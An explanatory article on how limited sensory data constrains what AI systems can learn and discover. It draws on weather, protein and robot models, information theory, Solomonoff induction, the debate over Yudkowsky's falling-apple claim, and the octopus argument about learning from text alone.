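# Limited sensory access and discovery: whether data bounds what an AI system can learn about the world

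## What does it mean for a system's access to the world to be limited?

A machine-learning system can learn about the world only through its data. The data may be text that people wrote, readings from instruments, the output of simulations or, in some laboratories, the results of experiments that the system chose. Each of these sources leaves out most of the world.

Researchers disagree about how much limited access to the world matters. Some expect that a system with enough computing power could use modest data to work out much of what science has yet to find. Others expect such a system to stall until somebody builds the instruments, runs the trials and waits for the results. They disagree partly because "limited access" can refer to several different shortages and "discovery" to several different achievements.

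### Four limits on what reaches a system

A system's access to the world can be limited in several ways. Its sensors may miss some variables or measure others imprecisely. People may have gathered its data under a limited range of conditions. The system may also be unable to intervene, which means setting a variable by its own action and observing the result.

Weather forecasting shows the first three clearly. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has run operationally since February 2025. The model represents the upper atmosphere as temperature, humidity, wind and geopotential (roughly, the height at which a given pressure occurs) at 13 pressure levels. Earlier versions did not include soil moisture, which matters for forecasting drought,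 and could pick up its effects only through the variables they did include.

The data are also limited in precision. The model's grid points lie about 0.25° apart, roughly 28 kilometres at the equator, so a storm a few kilometres wide is too small for its shape to appear in the data. The model's predecessor forecast too few heavy rainfalls over Europe. Moldovan and colleagues tentatively attribute this to such models' tendency to smooth their forecasts, and add that the coarse grid makes the forecasts less representative of any one place. The main training data cover only the conditions of 1979 to 2022, which include no ice age and no decade much warmer than the present one.

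The gaps are harder to see in protein data. A protein-structure model predicts the three-dimensional shape a chain of amino acids folds into. Its training data come mostly from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of experimentally determined structures. RCSB PDB, one of the partners that run the archive, counted 247,287 entries at the end of 2025. Of the structures deposited that year, 53.1% came from X-ray crystallography, which needs proteins packed into a crystal, and 45.3% from electron microscopy, usually of frozen samples. Both methods favour proteins that hold still. Many proteins have stretches with no fixed shape, and *Hallucinations in AlphaFold3 for Intrinsically Disordered Proteins* (2025) reports that AlphaFold 3, a leading structure model, gave some of these stretches high confidence scores. The test covered only 72 of the more than 3,000 proteins in the relevant database,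 so it gives little idea of how common the fault is. The paper also lists influences that AlphaFold 3 cannot represent, including lipids, the fatty molecules that make up cell membranes.

Unlike either of these models, a robot can push things and see what happens. *Physical AI* (2026) describes robot manipulation as grasping, moving and assembling objects through controlled contact, in surroundings that present an unbounded variety of objects and tasks. The training data are narrow by comparison. *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026) describes LingBot-VLA, a robot-control model trained on about 20,000 hours (a little over two years) of real-world recordings from nine types of two-armed robot.

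The table compares these cases with a language model trained on text. The protein row is based on *RumiFold* (2026), a model that both predicts how proteins fold and answers questions about them.

| System | Variables registered | Precision | Conditions in the data | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-trained language model | Words, numbers and symbols that people wrote down | That of the writer's wording or figures | Whatever people chose to record and publish | None while it learns from a fixed body of text |
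| Weather model of Moldovan and colleagues | Wind, temperature, humidity, pressure, rain, cloud, soil moisture and others | About 0.25°, in six-hour steps | Earth's weather, 1979–2022 | None |
| Protein model of *RumiFold* | Amino-acid sequences and the positions of atoms | 3.5 ångströms or better for experimental structures | Crystals and frozen samples released before 2022, plus structures that AlphaFold predicted | None |
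| Robot model of *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* | Images, instructions in words, and movements | That of the cameras and joint sensors | About 20,000 hours on nine types of two-armed robot | Yes, on objects within reach |

An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre. Neighbouring carbon atoms in a protein are about 1.5 ångströms apart, so the blurriest structures in that training set do not show individual atoms.

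The last column needs a qualification. A robot acts when it is in use, but if its model was trained on a fixed set of recordings, it learned from movements that somebody else chose. Conversely, operators can connect a language model to software or laboratory equipment, which lets it intervene in ways that its training text did not.

### Training, loss and sample efficiency

A model contains many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training adjusts them so that the model's predictions fit the data better. In the cycle that Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* describes for a neural network, the system makes a prediction for each example in a batch and compares it with the right answer. This comparison gives the loss, which Google's beginner lesson *Linear regression* defines as a number for how wrong the predictions are. The system then changes its parameters slightly in the direction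 that lowers the loss, and takes the next batch.

In the ECMWF case the model receives the state of the atmosphere six hours ago and now, and predicts the state six hours ahead. Its loss is the mean squared error, which averages the squares of the misses:

loss = (1/*n*) × Σ (predicted − actual)²

Suppose a model forecasts temperatures of 14 and 21 degrees at two places, and the thermometers then show 15 and 18. The errors are 1 and 3 degrees, and the loss is the average of their squares, 1 and 9, which is 5. A language model goes through the same cycle with text. It predicts the next token, which is a word or piece of a word, and its loss is high when it gave a low probability to the token that actually followed.

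A low loss is evidence that a model predicts well only for cases like those in its training data. The training distribution consists of the kinds of cases the data came from and how often each occurs, and a case unlike them is out of distribution. The mismatch can be subtle. ECMWF's weather models learn mostly from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather at a resolution of about 31 kilometres, but a live forecast starts from the centre's current analysis, at about 9 kilometres. *AIFS-SUBS* (2026), which describes a model for forecasts several weeks ahead, warns that a model trained on one of these products can meet a distribution shift when it starts from the other, even though both describe the same atmosphere. To address this, the model was trained further on a mixture of the two.

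Sample efficiency is how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of performance, and it is low in current language models. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) puts the training data of Meta's language model Llama 3 at about 15 trillion tokens, and the words a 13-year-old has heard or read at perhaps 100 million. Even allowing for tokens being shorter than words, the model's data is about a hundred thousand times larger. *Baby Scale* (2026) reports that language models trained on transcripts of what individual small children heard improved acceptably on grammar tests when given more data, but gained less on tests of meaning and world knowledge than models trained on artificial text.

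Poor sample efficiency matters little where examples are quick and easy to produce, as they are in chess but not in clinical trials. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* cites AlphaZero, a game-playing program that mastered chess in four hours of training because a computer can simulate games at enormous speed.

Sample efficiency is also a property of the learning algorithm rather than the trained model. Tom Davidson makes this distinction in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), noting that a network trained on chess plays Go badly, but the algorithm that trained it can learn Go from scratch. The claim that "AI generalises poorly" may therefore be true of the network but false of the algorithm.

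### Short of data or short of computing

Learning is data-limited when new data would improve it more than extra computing or a larger model would, and compute-limited when extra computing would help more than new data. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) defines "data-bound" more strictly, as the state in which only additional data can lower the loss. It also defines a "model-bound" state, in which neither more data nor more computing improves a model of a given size.

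Whether data or computing limits a model on a given task can depend on how much data is available. *Scaling Laws, Tabular Data and Actuarial Ratemaking Models* (2026) shows this in models that set insurance prices from tables of records. The exponent for how steeply loss falls as computing grows was about 0.0066 with 5% of the records, so extra computing barely helped. With all the records, it was about 0.058, nearly nine times as large. When records were scarce, larger models in some families did worse than smaller ones. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) applies the same distinction to language models, where the best use of a computing budget depends on which resource is scarce, and computing becomes the constraint when text is plentiful. Researchers describe such trade-offs with scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to many training runs that predict loss from model size, data and computing.

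A shortage of data can be hard to fix, as in the case of weather. Moldovan and colleagues ran the main phase of training for 260,000 steps of 16 examples each, or about 4.2 million examples in all. The 44 years of data contain only about 386,000 hours, so even if every hour supplied a separate example, the model saw each one about ten times on average. More computing could increase the number of repeats, but it would not extend the weather record.

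Both terms concern average error over the training distribution, and here they can mislead. A model may be compute-limited by this measure while it lacks a variable altogether, since the loss contains no penalty for failing to predict what nobody recorded. It therefore helps to ask what sort of data is missing. Davidson's essay, whose main claim is that shortages of data would slow a rapid, self-reinforcing growth of AI capability without stopping it, uses a division that he credits to Herbie Bradley:

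- Quantity: more data of a kind already in the collection, such as more Wikipedia articles.
- Quality: data that teach the same skills at a higher standard, such as expert step-by-step solutions to hard mathematics problems.
- Coverage: data on knowledge and skills that the collection lacks, such as how to operate the machines in a factory.

Gaps in coverage are easy to overlook in a large dataset. Another example in Forethought's essay is a dataset that contains many finished financial spreadsheets but no record of anyone building one. Adding a million more finished spreadsheets would not fill that gap.

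The division into quantity, quality and coverage also applies fairly well to instruments. For a weather model, another year of the same readings adds quantity, finer and more accurate readings of the same variables improve quality, and adding soil moisture to data that lacked it extends coverage. The division also clarifies a complaint about protein data. *Pearl* (2025), which presents a model of how proteins bind to small molecules, blames the "limited and biased" contents of the Protein Data Bank for models that memorise known structures and do poorly on novel ones. The archive released 17,589 new structures in 2025. If they resemble the old ones, they add quantity but do much less to reduce the bias. Pearl's developers added artificially generated complexes to widen the range of chemistry, which assumes that the generator gets the unfamiliar chemistry right.

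### Four things called discovery

Philosophers have used "discovery" to mean anything from a flash of insight to successful science as a whole, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery*. Four achievements called discovery differ considerably in the data they require.

One kind of discovery is proving what follows from known premises. Greek geometers spoke of finding a theorem by analysis. The premises contain everything the proof will use, so the search requires no measurement, though it may take centuries or vast amounts of computing.

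Another is finding a pattern in existing data. Langley and Zytkow, who worked on programs for machine discovery, defined the task of "empirical discovery" as finding one or more general laws that summarise a given set of observations. Their example of a descriptive law is the ideal gas law, which relates the temperature, volume and pressure of a gas in a container. Once the readings are recorded, finding the law is a matter of search. But if the experimenters had let the temperature drift without recording it, no search of the data could have found the relation among the three quantities.

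Proposing a new law here means going beyond a summary of the data to make claims about cases nobody has measured, and often about things nobody has seen. Langley and Zytkow contrast the gas law, which is descriptive, with the kinetic theory of gases, which explains it by analogy with colliding balls, though they regard description and explanation as two ends of a continuum. Making such a proposal may take only thought, and philosophers disagree about whether it counts as a discovery before it is verified. William Whewell, the nineteenth-century philosopher, included verification in discovery, and he required an idea both to account for known facts and to predict phenomena not yet observed. Many later philosophers used "discovery" to mean only coming up with the new idea.

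The remaining achievement is detecting a new phenomenon, which means establishing that something exists or occurs. This requires an instrument that responds to the phenomenon and someone or something that notices the response.

A single episode can combine several of these. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn held that discovering a new kind of thing requires both observing that it exists and grasping what it is. Schindler's *Scientific Discovery: That-Whats and What-Thats* defends this view with two cases, one in which the observation came first and one in which the understanding did. In the first, Ronald Mason reported in 1958 that he and Arthur Raff had mapped bands of unusually strong and weak magnetism on the floor of the eastern Pacific. They could not explain the bands, and their models ignored the weak ones. In 1963 Vine, Matthews and Morley supplied the missing idea, which was that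 molten rock continually forms new sea floor at the ocean ridges and preserves the direction of Earth's magnetic field, which reverses from time to time.

Peter Higgs and others worked out the mechanism behind the Higgs boson in 1964, and physicists at CERN's Large Hadron Collider detected the particle in 2012. The theory had not settled what the collider would find. Some physicists hoped for a particle that would contradict the standard model, and they could not rule one out until the collider ran.

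A much better reasoner, shown the magnetic map in 1958, might have saved some or all of those five years. But in 1964 the same reasoner would still have needed a collider, or some other way to produce the particle. The question for AI systems is which of the remaining discoveries need new observations and which need only more thought about existing ones.

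## What can unlimited computing extract from limited observations?

Information theory answers part of this question with a theorem called the data-processing inequality. The theorem concerns a chain of three things: a fact about the world *W*, the recorded data *X*, and the output *Y* that a computer works out from *X*. If the computer has no other access to *W*, then

I(*Y*; *W*) ≤ I(*X*; *W*)

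*I* is mutual information, the average number of bits by which learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. It is zero when the two quantities are independent, and one bit when a reading settles a yes-or-no question whose answers were equally likely. However long the computer runs, its output contains no more information about *W* than the data did.

The proof is short. The information that *X* and *Y* together hold about *W* comes to the same total whichever of them one counts first:

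I(*X*; *W*) + I(*Y*; *W* | *X*) = I(*Y*; *W*) + I(*X*; *W* | *Y*)

The vertical bar means "given". The computer made *Y* from *X* alone, so *Y* adds nothing for someone who already has *X*, and the second term is zero. The last term cannot be negative, so the inequality follows. It also holds if the computation uses random numbers.

The theorem rules out some remedies for scarce data. One is augmentation, which means making extra training examples by transforming existing ones. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (Grosso, Mikuni and Heinrich, 2026), a review of machine learning in fundamental physics, discusses several versions of it. A rotated picture of a galaxy is a valid extra example because physics has no preferred direction, but it adds no information beyond the original picture and this symmetry. Examples from a generative model carry the model's assumptions, and a wrong model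 makes the error worse. Examples for conditions that nobody has measured are predictions, which can guide a search but cannot replace the measurement.

The condition about "no other access" matters because a learner can fill gaps in its data with information from elsewhere. A program that sharpens a blurred photograph of a face, for example, adds detail based on photographs of thousands of other faces. That detail may be a good guess, but it will be wrong wherever the blur hid something unusual about this face. Whatever a learner assumes before it sees the data is called its prior, and much of the dispute over limited data is about how much a good prior can make up for what the data lacks.

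### Noise and blindness

Suppose a sensor reports a yes-or-no fact and gets it wrong 10% of the time. A single reading then carries about 0.53 bits. If an observer takes five readings and goes with the majority, the verdict is wrong only when at least three of the five are wrong:

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086

A majority vote of five readings has an error rate of 0.86%, and with eleven readings it falls to about 0.03%. This is consistent with the inequality because five readings contain more information than one. The vote discards some of that information. If yes and no were equally likely beforehand, a 3–2 majority is right with odds of 9 to 1 and a 5–0 majority with odds of 59,049 to 1, but someone who hears only the verdict cannot tell how large the majority was.

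If a sensor is wrong 49% of the time, taking the majority of about 13,500 readings would bring the error down to 1%. At 50%, the readings are coin tosses, and even a million of them contain no information about the fact being measured. A sensor's readings are equally uninformative about a variable that never reaches it, so neither repetition nor computing power will reveal that variable.

A sensor is totally blind to a variable less often than it might seem, because the variable can affect others that the sensor does measure, as soil moisture did for the early European weather model. The inequality then allows a reasoner to recover whatever information about the variable those measurements contain, which may be very little.

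The calculation for five readings also assumes that their errors are independent. If the readings all come from one badly calibrated instrument, voting does not remove the error they share. Grosso and colleagues give the example of an analysis with a 5% systematic uncertainty from its detector's resolution. Better machine learning might reduce the statistical uncertainty to 0.1%, but this would not improve the analysis.

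Some questions stay open even when the instruments work well. In cosmology, certain combinations of parameters predict almost the same observations. Such parameters are not identifiable, meaning that no amount of the available kind of data would settle them. Some questions of cause and effect are also like this for a learner that observes without intervening. Cosmologists can separate such parameters with other kinds of measurement or with strong prior assumptions, but they still have only one universe to observe. New surveys will photograph billions of galaxies, all from the same set of initial conditions.

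### What computing can add

Taken alone, the inequality seems to rule out learning that does happen. Mathematicians learn new things from axioms they already have. AlphaZero, the chess program, started from the rules and used no human games, yet its trained network holds megabytes of strategy. Since the rules and the training method fit in a short program, almost none of this is new information under classical information theory.

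Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, trace the puzzle to an assumption. The classical measures describe an observer with unlimited computing power, for whom the rules of chess and the best way to play are equally available. They propose a measure for observers who have only a limited time, *T*. Consider every program *P* that can assign probabilities to the data *X* within that time. Each program has a length in bits, |*P*|, and leaves some bits of the data still to specify, because its predictions are imperfect. Choose the program *P*\* with the smallest total:

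*P*\* = arg min { |*P*| + E[log₂ 1/*P*(*X*)] }

The epiplexity of the data is the length of the winning program, S_T(*X*) = |*P*\*|. It measures the structure that this observer can extract. The rest of the total is the time-bounded entropy, H_T(*X*) = E[log₂ 1/*P*\*(*X*)], which measures what still looks random to the observer.

A long record of coin tosses has high entropy but almost no epiplexity, because the short program "every sequence is equally likely" predicts it as well as any other program could. An endless repetition of 01 is low in both. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short seed into a long string of digits. By Shannon's measure, the string contains only the information in the seed. But if the generator is secure, the new measure gives the string nearly the maximum entropy for an observer who lacks the time to work backwards to the seed.

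Their experiments used cellular automata, in which a row of cells, each 0 or 1, is updated repeatedly. A fixed rule sets each cell's new value from its current value and those of its two neighbours. They trained language models to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 updates from a random start. Under rule 15, the models soon predicted perfectly and had little to learn. Under rule 30, they made no progress. Under rule 54, they kept improving as computing increased and learned a good deal of structure. The three rules are equally short and generating the data took the same amount of computing, so the difference in learning comes from the data each rule produced.

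A synthetic dataset can therefore be worth training on, and a simulation can teach something to the people who wrote it. But the structure in the rule 54 data was implicit in the rule and the starting rows. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) reflects this distinction by defining epiplexity in two ways. The first is the mutual information between an agent's internal state and its environment, to which the data-processing inequality applies. The second is the compute-bounded quantity of Finzi and colleagues, which people can estimate without an independent record of the environment. An agent that has stopped observing can raise the second by computing, but not the first.

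In one of the automaton experiments, the researchers ran rule 30 for four updates on 32 cells, hid *h* of the starting cells from the model, and had it predict the result. With enough training, the loss fell to *h* bits and stayed there. The computing needed to reach that level grew exponentially with *h*, as one would expect if the model were testing all 2^*h* ways to fill in the hidden cells. More computing therefore let the model work out everything the visible cells implied about the result, but it could not make up for the *h* missing bits.

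The measure has limits, which its inventors acknowledge. High epiplexity means that a model has absorbed a lot of structure, which may or may not be useful for a given task. In a test with chess records, models that saw the final position before the moves acquired more structure than models that saw the moves first. They were better at judging which side was ahead, but no better at chess puzzles. Using published scaling laws, Finzi and colleagues also calculate that with unlimited computing, a dataset's epiplexity approaches a ceiling that depends on the dataset's size.

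### Solomonoff induction

The inequality caps what a reasoner can get from data, without indicating how little data a perfect reasoner would need. The standard way to study that question is Solomonoff induction, which the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff introduced in the 1960s. It treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about where the data come from. A program *p* of length |*p*| bits gets the weight 2^(−|*p*|), so each extra bit of length halves its weight. The probability of a string of data *x* is the combined weight of all programs whose output begins with *x*:

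M(*x*) = Σ 2^(−|*p*|)

The method predicts the next digit by discarding every program that the data contradict and combining the predictions of the rest according to their weights. Suppose the data so far are 01010101. For illustration, suppose also that a program that repeats 01 forever takes 20 bits, and one that prints these eight digits and then only ones takes 28. Both fit the data, but the shorter program has 2⁸, or 256, times the weight, so the method assigns a high probability to 0 as the next digit.

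If a program of *K* bits generates the data, the method makes at most *K* mistakes. That program begins with weight 2^(−*K*) and keeps it, since no observation contradicts it. Each time the method predicts the wrong digit, programs holding at least half of the remaining weight were also wrong, and they drop out. The total weight starts at 1 or less, at least halves with every mistake and can never fall below 2^(−*K*), so there can be no more than *K* mistakes. For example, if a full description of the source takes 1,000 bits, the method will predict wrongly at most 1,000 times, even over an endless stream of data.

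Solomonoff proved a more general version for sources that are partly random. If μ is the true probability of the next digit and some program can compute it, then over the whole of time

Σ E[(M − μ)²] ≤ (ln 2 / 2) × K(μ)

where M is the method's own probability for that digit and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program for μ. The squared errors add up to a finite number, about 0.35 times that length.

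In theory, a reasoner can learn a lot from little data. If its prior leaves a million equally likely possibilities, it needs only about 20 yes-or-no observations to find the right one, provided that each observation rules out half of the remaining candidates. Physicists can write the known fundamental laws on about a page, so a megabyte of data would seem to be more than enough to identify them.

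However, the guarantee limits only mistakes about the data stream. If two worlds would produce the same stream, no amount of that data can distinguish them, and the one with the shorter description stays ahead whether or not it is true. The *K* bits must also describe the whole source, including the camera's position and the objects in view as well as the laws of physics. Program lengths also depend on the programming language. Finzi and colleagues give the standard result that changing the language alters them by at most a fixed number of bits. That number hardly matters over a long run of data, but over a short one it can decide which hypothesis leads.

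No computer can carry out the method. Finding M(*x*) exactly requires knowing which programs will eventually print *x*, and some programs keep running without printing anything more. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can tell whether a program will finish, and the same limit applies here. A computer can run more and more programs for longer and longer, adding the weight of each one that prints *x*. The sum rises towards the true value, but nobody can tell how far below it the sum still is.

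One computable substitute is the "speed prior", which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2002. It penalises programs for taking a long time as well as for being long. Such substitutes lose some of the guarantee, and having less computing power can then mean needing more data. Finzi and colleagues cite a proof about detecting a faint pattern that involves only a few of many variables. Some procedures can detect it with the fewest samples theoretically possible, but if a widely used assumption about which problems are hard is correct, every procedure that runs in reasonable time needs more.

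### Three frames of a falling apple

The most debated application of these ideas is *That Alien Message* (2008), a short story by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI. In the story, stars begin to brighten and dim, one each second, and spell out a message of 4,194,304 bits over a month and a half. Humanity, whose average IQ is 140, studies the message for years and starts to infer the physics of the universe that sent it. The moral is that even Einstein used his senses very inefficiently. Yudkowsky writes that a superintelligence that reasoned by Bayes' rule and watched a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame, though "perhaps not [as] the dominant hypothesis, compared to Newtonian mechanics". He adds that it might guess the theory from one frame if it saw a bent blade of grass.

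Yudkowsky accepts that data limit what can be learned. He says that one more bit cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability, and that a bit contains no information about anything with which it is wholly uncorrelated. But he argues that humans are nowhere near this limit, and that people wrongly imagine it is close to what they can do.

The apple example is simple enough to work through. Between one frame and the next a falling object moves a little further than it did in the previous interval, and the increase equals the acceleration times the square of the interval. At 30 frames a second this is

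9.8 × (1/30)² ≈ 0.011 metres

or about 11 mm. If the picture is 720 pixels high and shows one metre of the scene, 11 mm is about eight pixels. A program that can locate the apple to a tenth of a pixel would know the acceleration to within roughly 3%. Three frames are therefore enough to show that the apple accelerates, although only in pixels per frame, since nothing in the picture gives the size of an apple or the speed of the camera.

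Einstein's and Newton's theories give almost the same predictions near the Earth's surface. Relativistic corrections there are of the order of *GM*/*Rc*², where *M* and *R* are the Earth's mass and radius, or about 7 parts in 10 billion. For 11 mm, the correction is less than a hundred-billionth of a metre, under a tenth of the width of an atom.

Averaging could remove the noise, as with the unreliable sensor, but it would take about six million years of continuous video from the same camera, assuming perfectly independent errors. Even then, the reasoner could not identify the correction unless it knew the local strength of gravity to ten digits from some other source. Gravity weakens with height, and lifting the apple by 2 mm changes its acceleration by the same 7 parts in 10 billion, so the reasoner could account for the whole correction by supposing that local gravity was very slightly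 stronger or weaker.

By Bayes' rule, the odds between two theories after an observation equal the odds before it, multiplied by how many times more probable one theory made the observation than the other did. Here the multiplier is so close to 1 that the difference doesn't matter. Three uncompressed frames of 1280 by 720 pixels contain about 66 million bits, nearly sixteen times as much as the message in the story, but less than a million-billionth of one bit, in the apple's motion, helps decide between Newton and Einstein. If the reasoner's prior made general relativity 20 bits longer to describe than Newtonian gravity, the odds against it would be about a million to one both before and after the video.

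So the claim means different things depending on what the superintelligence must achieve:

| Achievement | What it takes | Are three frames enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting that the apple accelerates | Measuring a change of about 11 mm | Yes |
| Raising general relativity as one possibility | Mathematics and a long search | Yes, though the frames contribute little |
| Ranking it close to Newtonian gravity | A prior on which the two are about equally simple | Only if the prior already does so |
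| Confirming it against Newtonian gravity | An observation on which the two theories differ measurably | No |

Even in the story, years of work on the first message do not settle its origin, and two rival theories survive. A second message arrives a decade later, and its first 128 bits decisively favour one of them. The third message forces a major revision of the physics that people had built on that theory.

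### The objections and the replies

titotal, a computational physicist who writes under that name, made the fullest case against the claim. The post takes Yudkowsky to mean that the superintelligence has no other information and that the frames give it real grounds for belief. It concedes that the early frames would teach such a mind a great deal. Two views of a slightly rotated apple could suggest solid objects in three dimensions, and three frames could suggest acceleration. After that the returns fall quickly, since frame 21 looks much as the previous 20 would lead one to expect.

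The video would be misleading evidence about gravity. According to Newton, all masses attract each other, but two apples dropped side by side fall in parallel, with no visible tendency to approach. The attraction between two 100-gram apples half a metre apart is under three trillionths of a newton, and in ten seconds it would move each of them by about a nanometre. (titotal gives a tenth of this distance, apparently from forgetting to divide the force by the apple's mass, but the error does not affect the argument.) A gentle breeze pushes billions of times harder, and if it consistently pushed the apples together, more video would not help to separate the two effects. When Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between masses in the 1790s, he needed a 160-kilogram ball, a delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

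Rival explanations are also simpler. The ground might exert a constant force on everything, or the camera might be in an accelerating spaceship. To arrive at Newton's law, the reasoner must suppose that an object some 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in the picture lies out of view. The blade of grass does not help either, because its shape depends on its stiffness and density, which the camera cannot measure.

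The spaceship is an awkward example for the critic, however, because Einstein began his work on general relativity with the idea that someone in a closed, accelerating box could not tell the acceleration from gravity. A mind that took the rival explanation seriously would have found the same starting point.

Defenders of the claim have mostly argued about the prior. They say the apple's fall fits both theories equally well, so it gives no reason to treat Newton's as the default. They also argue that general relativity looks complicated because people learn flat geometry first. Its central equation is short, and the theory might seem at least as natural as Newton's to a mind used to curved geometry. titotal answered that the equation becomes very long when its terms are expanded, and that anyone programming a falling apple would use neither theory and would make it accelerate at a constant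 rate. One defender replied that this confuses two kinds of simplicity, because a law can be short to state but slow to compute, and Solomonoff's weights depend only on length. A speed prior would favour the programmer's shortcut, so the ranking depends partly on which prior is right for a reasoner with finite resources, and nobody has settled that.

Another reply is that the picture contains much more than the fall. Shadows, reflections and refraction in drops of water all depend on how light behaves, and Einstein reached relativity through the theory of light. This is probably the most promising route, since a camera records these effects, but it is still a long one. A webcam reduces light to three numbers for each point, and as titotal objected, a mind cannot reconstruct a spectrum from them without knowing what the three colour filters let through.

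Some defenders argue from the fact that the picture exists at all. Most possible laws of physics would not produce apples or anyone to photograph them, so the reasoner can discount those laws. But the two sample images in titotal's post, of an apple and of grass, were computer graphics made by software that used neither theory of gravity. The defenders answered that the people who made the software must live under some physical laws. That is fair, but a reasoner who argues this way is relying on its prior about which universes contain people who make images, and learns very little from the pixels.

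One technical objection is that, under Solomonoff induction, a theory of gravity must be combined with an account of how the world produces these particular pixels, including a planet, an apple, a camera and a file format. That account could be far longer than the laws themselves, so programs with stranger laws but a simpler route to the pixels might rank above the true one. One defender guessed that a megabyte would cover the account. Nobody has calculated its length, which would determine how many frames even an ideal reasoner needs.

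*Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, an essay by a pseudonymous computer scientist, distinguishes the "maximum inference", meaning everything that follows from the data, from what a reasoner can work out in practice. The maximum can be low. For example, if someone has three siblings and mentions only that the first is male and the second female, no intelligence can deduce the sex of the third. Even when the maximum is high, the author argues, reaching it takes a sequence of steps, and a system can skip steps only by reusing knowledge it already has. On this view, a superintelligence that starts with no knowledge of the world is a contradiction. The author also counts a strong prior as knowledge, which has to come from somewhere.

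Readers of the essay raised two objections. AlphaZero rediscovered centuries of chess theory from the rules alone, and the human genome, which supplies whatever people know at birth, fits in less than a gigabyte. The author replied that AlphaZero had to play a huge number of games, and that turning a genome into a brain requires the machinery of a living cell as well as the DNA. Both replies are reasonable, but the genome still suggests that a very useful prior can be compact, even though evolution took hundreds of millions of years of contact with the world to produce this one.

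Another reader took the apple line to describe what an ideal machine, beyond any physical computer, might do with Solomonoff induction. On that reading, the claim that the machine would raise the hypothesis is close to trivial, because Solomonoff induction gives every computable theory some weight before it has seen any frames. For a machine that somebody could build, the claim depends on how fast the machine can search and what it knew beforehand. Some of those who argued with titotal declined to defend the three-frame figure and kept only the broader point that a far better reasoner would get much more from the same data than people do.

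A hypothesis can be valuable even when it cannot yet be confirmed, because it shows where to look. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit turns slightly faster than Newtonian gravity predicts. The excess is now put at about 43 arcseconds a century, or roughly a hundredth of a degree. In 1915 Einstein showed, without new observations, that general relativity accounts for it. The theory also predicted that the Sun would deflect passing starlight by 1.75 arcseconds, twice the Newtonian value. To test this, astronomers had to photograph the stars around the Sun during a total eclipse, which they did in 1919 from Brazil and an island off West Africa.

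## How much of the world can be learned from text alone?

Language models get most of their information about the world second-hand, from what people have written about things they sensed or worked out. Researchers have long disagreed about how much of the world can be learned this way.

The best-known pessimistic argument comes from *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), by the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. They imagine two people, A and B, who are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. It then cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It handles small talk well, and when A describes a new catapult for coconuts, it can send the sort of praise that B used to send.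 Then a bear attacks A, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus cannot help, because it has no idea what a bear or a stick is.

Bender and Koller define form as the observable part of language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as the relation between form and something outside language, above all what the speaker intends to communicate. Since a collection of text contains only form, they conclude that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning, however much text it is given.

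The bear example has held up poorly as a prediction, because current chatbots answer questions like A's sensibly. But the octopus had seen only two people's messages, whereas a chatbot has learned from countless accounts of bears and sticks, and its developers have also trained it on people's judgements of its answers. The octopus may have failed more because its data covered too little than because it couldn't see. Whether a chatbot's words mean anything to it is a separate question, which matters less for discovery than which facts it can get right.

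The usual reply to the octopus argument is that text records what other people have sensed. People write that lemons are yellow because they have seen lemons, so patterns in their words depend on patterns in the world. *Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts* (2026) predicts that if people's use of words encodes bodily experience, simple statistics on text should recover some of it.

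However, the data-processing inequality implies that a model can recover only what writers put into the text, and they leave out a great deal. *FriendBench* (2026) tests whether people can tell if two speakers already know each other. Individual raters were right 49.9% of the time from a transcript, 56.3% from sound and 60.9% from video with sound. A majority vote among raters raised accuracy to only 51.0% for transcripts, compared with 63.5% for sound and 71.9% for video with sound. Adding raters barely helped with transcripts, just as taking more readings does not help with a sensor that is wrong half the time.

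### Colours, places and dates

Abdou and colleagues, in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021), tested the reply on colour. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the distance between two embeddings shows how differently the model treats the words. The researchers compared these distances with those in CIELAB, a colour space in which distance approximates how different two colours look. If a model has learned something about how colours look, its embedding for "red" should be closer to the one for "orange" than to the one for "blue".

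This method, representational similarity analysis, summarises the match over all pairs as a correlation. The correlation is 1 when the pairs have the same order in both sets of distances and 0 when the two sets are unrelated. Abdou and colleagues found a significant match, which was better for warm colours than for cool ones. They thought a perfect match was unlikely because people use colour words for more than naming what they see.

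Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark looked for maps in *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023). They took the numbers inside a Llama 2 model as it processed a place name, *h*₁, *h*₂ and so on, and looked for fixed weights that would turn them into a coordinate:

latitude ≈ *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *b*

A linear probe is a formula that estimates a quantity, such as a place's latitude, from a weighted sum of a model's internal activations. Researchers fitted the weights on some places and tested them on others, then did the same with dates for historical figures, artworks and news headlines. The probes recovered the rough layout of the world and the rough order of events from models that had processed only text. Writers mention neighbouring towns together and give travel times, and many such remarks combined contain enough information to work out roughly where places are, even if no single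 writer meant to map them.

A probe shows that information is present, but not that the model uses it. Gurnee and Tegmark also had to supply true coordinates to fit the probe's weights. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) cites an experiment in which Lepori and colleagues gave language models a random walk through a network of states. The models' internal numbers came to reflect the network's layout, but the models largely failed to use this information.

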